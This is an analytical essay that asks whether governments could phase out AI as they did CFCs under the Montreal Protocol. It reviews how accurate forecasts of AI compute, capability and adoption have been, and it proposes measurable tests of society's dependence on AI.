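Governments have phased out a widely used technology before. Around 1930, chemists developed gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as refrigerants that were safer in the home than earlier ones, some of which were poisonous or flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Rich countries had ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with temporary exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

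Substitutes made this much easier. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. The main substitute for AI is people who can still do the work without it, but they cost more and will eventually retire.

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which helped governments monitor production. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, with TSMC making nearly all of the processors. Large data centres are also visible from space. Governments could therefore limit the growth of AI if they agreed to. They would find it harder to remove AI that already exists, since anyone can copy a model's files, whereas making CFCs takes a chemical plant.

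An agreement to give up AI would also be harder to reach than the one to give up CFCs. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone, and everyone on Earth shared the danger. People disagree about which of AI's harms matter most, and some of the worst are still predictions. Countries also did not have to fear that giving up CFCs would leave them militarily weaker than a rival, as they might with AI. Trump has encouraged rapid AI development because he wants to stay ahead of China.

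AI lacks most of the features that made CFCs easy to remove. But governments could ban only the most dangerous kinds of AI and leave the rest in use. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for this narrower policy, because it ended the use of particular chemicals while people kept refrigeration.

### One supplier or all of AI

Companies are much easier to do without than AI as a whole. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot, 14 percent Meta AI, 8 percent Grok, 6 percent Claude and 3 percent Character.ai. These shares add up to 116 percent, although only 49 percent of adults used any chatbot, so the average user had

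116 ÷ 49 ≈ 2.4 chatbots

Someone who uses two AI models can lose one without much trouble. Most businesses also had alternatives when Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026.

Rival suppliers offer little protection against a ban that covers all of them. Suppose a firm can use any of three suppliers, and each has a 2 percent chance of shutting down in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is

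0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or one in 125,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the government bans all three, the total risk is about 1 percent, almost all of it from the ban.

Open-weight models, which were only months behind the best closed ones in 2026, protect users against a supplier's failure and, to some extent, against a ban. A government can order a company to switch off its service, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. If a ban made using these models illegal, a hospital running one on its own computers would probably stop, but a criminal might not.

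A ban could still greatly reduce how much people use AI. The strongest open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary laptop, and serving millions of people cheaply takes data centres that inspectors can find. A determined government could probably end cheap mass use of these models within its borders. People could still run smaller models on private machines and use AI services through foreign websites. Closing off those services would take the cooperation of other countries, above all China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models.

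## How good are forecasts of AI's spread?

Governments could restrict AI more easily while most people can still manage without it, so it matters how soon people come to depend on it. People have been making forecasts about AI for more than 60 years. They have done fairly well at predicting computing power and much worse at predicting which jobs AI would take over.

### Compute

In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in the compute used to train AI would soon slow. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous model from 2012. CSET thought it almost certain that high costs, a limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would end growth at this pace, and said the slowdown might already have begun.

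A 600,000-fold increase in eight years is about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so growth has hardly slowed. The warning looks better against a steeper trend that OpenAI researchers described in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months (more than 11-fold a year), which nobody sustained.

CSET was right about the obstacles, since the industry still worries about chips and money, but they took longer to matter than CSET expected. Growth in the largest training runs may have paused in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project checks its own AI 2027 scenario against events, estimates that by early 2026 no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. This estimate is very uncertain because companies keep such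 figures secret. An average growth rate since 2020 could easily hide a year-long pause.

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 has done well so far, partly because two errors offset each other. The world's stock of compute grew faster than he expected, and OpenAI's share of it grew more slowly. Compute is easier to predict than most things about AI because companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them.

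### Ability

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than 60 years later, over three times as long as he had allowed, the best AI agent fell short of a human professional on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, which includes only work done on a computer.

Recent forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months usually took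 between six and 18 months.

A survey from spring 2026 shows how quickly a cautious forecast can go out of date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys scientists, economists, policy researchers and others about AI, asked its members to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

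AI 2027, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress in its first year. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The predictions about compute were more accurate, and they make up seven of the 15, so the average pace rises to 75 percent when the group weights all the predictions equally.

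In a note added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they had considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who took the scenario for a central estimate therefore expected AGI sooner than its creators did.

Knowing a field well doesn't reliably make someone better at forecasting it. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. That overall result is compatible with Todd's finding that experts did better on AI, because the tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

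### Radiologists, agents and revenue

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, counts this one as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

Hinton's remark combined a forecast of AI's ability with a forecast of its use. Even if AI had learned to read every scan better than a person by 2021, hospitals would still have needed radiologists to carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. Faster reading might also have led doctors to order more scans.

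By September 2026 the ledger had settled five forecasts. Only the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its sample is tiny and makes forecasters look bad. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. We can't conclude much from either success rate without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

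AI 2027 predicted AI's use more accurately than its abilities. It predicted that agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to catch on, and in March 2026 only 9 percent of weekly AI users had tried an agent that completes tasks on its own. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. The AI Futures Project reports that in a separate survey, forecasters' predictions for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies were only about half the true figure. Revenue can grow quickly while most people never use an agent, because a small number of programmers and companies spend so much. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they are predicting how many people will use AI or how heavily some will use it.

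Over the past two years, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI can do, while the best-known predictions about jobs have been too bold. People who hear of a new ability tend to assume that employers will use it at once. The pattern has exceptions, including Simon's prediction and the first year of AI 2027, but it also appears in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the older forecast's technical predictions held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not.

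It is therefore risky to use a forecaster's record on what AI can do to judge a claim about how widely it will be used. Jack Clark's prediction of autonomous companies by November 2027 looked 18 months ahead. Under Todd's rule that company leaders' forecasts can take up to three times as long as they expect to come true, such companies could arrive as late as November 2030. But the rule comes from forecasts of what AI can do, and an autonomous company also has to win customers.

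### What firms expected and what they did

Firms know their own plans, so they should be able to predict their use of AI better than outsiders can. Bonney and colleagues report that 18 percent of firms in the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026 used AI, and 22 percent expected to be using it within six months.

The later readings are a fair test because, as Willison records, the question's wording stayed the same from November 17, 2025 until October 19, 2026. The table shows each winter reading listed by Kent Applied next to the one from six months later.

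| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI | Two weeks ending | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 16 | 17.3% | May 17 | 20.6% |
| Nov 30 | 17.2% | May 31 | 20.6% |
| Dec 14 | 17.8% | Jun 14 | 20.6% |
| Dec 28 | 17.7% | Jun 28 | 21.7% |
| Jan 11 | 18.2% | Jul 12 | 21.5% |
| Jan 25 | 18.9% | Jul 26 | 21.8% |
| **Average** | **17.9%** | **Average** | **21.1%** |

Use rose by a little over three points instead of the four that firms had forecast, and passed 22 percent in early August. A forecast of no change would have been too low by more than three points. But the total can be right even if many individual firms are wrong, because a bakery that planned to use AI and never did cancels out a plumber who started without planning to.

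Firms have not always predicted so well. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares firms' expected and actual use of AI from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and most recently about as expected. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. Their expectations were more accurate by early 2025, when about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that actual use at the end of June was in line with this.

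The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error in firms' forecasts at no more than 2 percentage points. An error of that size would be small now, but it was large in late 2023, when only 3 to 5 percent of firms used AI. Accuracy also varied greatly between industries, and firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their use would grow by spring 2026. Forecasts from the summer of 2025 can't be graded properly because the survey question changed that November.

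Outsiders can easily misread a few months of this survey. From November 2025 to May 2026, business use of AI rose by about two points to just under 20 percent, and it rose another five by early October. The management professor Peter Cappelli cited the May figure as evidence that use had held steady for six months. The rise was hard to see in May because most firms are very small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found an increase among firms with 20 or more employees and no significant change among smaller ones.

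Executives and employees at the same firms disagree more about how AI will affect employment there. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2029.

### How one assumption changes Epoch's 47 percent

We cannot yet check long-range forecasts either, but we can see how much they depend on their assumptions. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, written in 2023, gives a 47 percent chance of transformative AI before 2043. It dates the arrival of transformative AI to the first year when AI causes world output or energy use to rise more than 30 percent above its previous peak, or leaves fewer than a billion people alive. AI could become indispensable without any of these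 happening.

The framework starts from the compute needed to train such an AI. Its central estimate is 10³² operations using 2023 methods, give or take a factor of about 1,000. The date then depends on how fast spending grows, chip performance per dollar improves and better methods reduce the compute required.

A simplified version shows how these combine. Suppose the largest training run in 2023 used 10²⁵ operations, so that the requirement was ten million times as large. If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the requirement every nine months, the rate Epoch AI cites for image recognition, the gap closes by a factor of about 12.5 a year (5 × 2.5):

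12.5^6.4 ≈ 10 million

Transformative AI would then arrive in about 2029. If compute grew only 1.7-fold a year, the factor would be 4.25 (1.7 × 2.5), and closing the gap would take 11 years, until 2034. The table shows the wait from 2023 under each assumption.

| Compute needed | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ operations | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10³² operations | 6 years | 11 years |
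| 10³⁵ operations | 9 years | 16 years |

If every date in Epoch AI's forecast were five years later, the chance of transformative AI before 2043 would fall from 47 percent to about 39 percent. That is the original forecast's chance for 2038, estimated from its figures of 34 percent for 2035 and 43 percent for 2040. A ten-year delay would lower the chance to about 28 percent. These are rough estimates, partly because Epoch AI's model already allows growth in spending to reach a ceiling.

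Other assumptions matter even more. Epoch AI also cites a model by Tom Davidson in which AI can do all human work by around 2040. That date moves to 2053 if AI that automates only some of the work does not speed up progress along the way. Some of the inputs are judgements. After some criticism, Epoch's author decided that the first version of the forecast gave transformative AI before 2030 an unrealistically low chance, and revised it slightly. In the final forecast, the most likely year is 2029, but the median is 2045.

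The framework's estimate of the world's AI hardware is already out of date. The 2023 estimate was at most $75 billion, equal to 2.5 million H100 chips, and under the framework that stock would have to grow at least tenfold before AI could transform economic growth. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s. The world economy is still growing far less than 30 percent a year, so an eightfold increase in hardware has not been enough.

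### What experts expect people to use AI for

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report forecasts from 339 experts. The median forecasts for the share of American working hours assisted by AI were 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030.

Reaching 18 percent would take much deeper use than today's. If 45 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, as in spring 2026, each would have to use it for 40 percent of their hours:

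0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18

If 80 percent of workers used it, each would need it for just under a quarter of their time.

That figure is very uncertain. Bettors in a play-money prediction market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, put a 31 percent chance on less than 15 percent of hours and a 20 percent chance on an answer outside the listed ranges, which ended at 50 percent. The market had few bets, so it is only a rough guide, but the forecasts range from AI as a helpful office tool to a complete change in how people work.

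Murphy and colleagues report a median forecast that 15 percent of adults will use AI for companionship daily by 2030. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives expert forecasts of 10 percent by 2027 and 30 percent by 2040, while the public expects 20 percent by 2040. In the March 2026 poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos, about 5 percent of American adults used AI weekly and had at some point used it for friendship or companionship. To reach 10 percent in 2027, that group would have to double, and everyone in it would have to use AI for companionship every day.

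LEAP's surveys from 2026 show experts becoming more confident that AI will be important. In April and May they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and a 35 percent chance that it would matter more. Yet their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. So they think AI could rival electricity in importance well before it can do every office job. But the forecast doesn't test what would happen if AI disappeared.

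The panel's tenth survey, in June and July, came closer to such a test. It asked experts to forecast the average payment that American chatbot users would want to give up AI for a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of about $450 in 2026 and, if AI progresses rapidly, $1,500 in 2030.

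Checking this forecast requires agreeing on how to measure the average. The March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found a mean of $124.50, but it capped each person's loss at $500. A survey with that cap could not produce a mean of $1,500, however much people came to need AI.

### Claims about dependence that someone could check

Most forecasts of AI's spread predict how many people will use it, for how long or at what cost. Hardly any predict what would happen if they lost it. Forecasters could put probabilities on more specific claims, such as these:

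| Who depends on AI | Claim |
|---|---|
| People | In 2030, at least half of weekly AI users refuse $1,000 to give up all AI for a month. |
| Firms | In 2030, firms employing a quarter of American workers cannot do 90 percent of their normal work after a week without AI. |
| Society | By 2030, a two-day test without the leading AI suppliers pushes banks holding most of a country's current accounts past their own limits for disrupted payments. |

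For people, the median payment they would want to give up AI for a month is a better measure than the mean, because a few heavy users cannot raise it much. In March 2026 the median was $11.48. A threshold of $1,000 is high, but search engines passed it in 2017, when the typical person wanted about $17,500 to give them up for a year, or nearly $1,500 a month. Researchers should offer real money, which they could afford by carrying out the offer for only a few randomly chosen participants. If the median were still below $50 in 2030, AI would not be indispensable to the typical user, even if everyone used it daily.

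The Census Bureau could add a question to its existing survey asking firms how well they could work without AI. Many managers would have to guess, so researchers should also ask a random sample of firms to switch AI off for a week and count the orders, claims or calls they handle. Firms that cannot safely switch it off everywhere, such as hospitals, could run the test in one department with AI on standby.

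British financial firms already have such limits, so regulators there would not need to invent a standard for the third claim. The banks would have to run the test at the same time, because they may share a backup supplier. They would also have to run it as a simulation, so that it would not affect customers' real payments.
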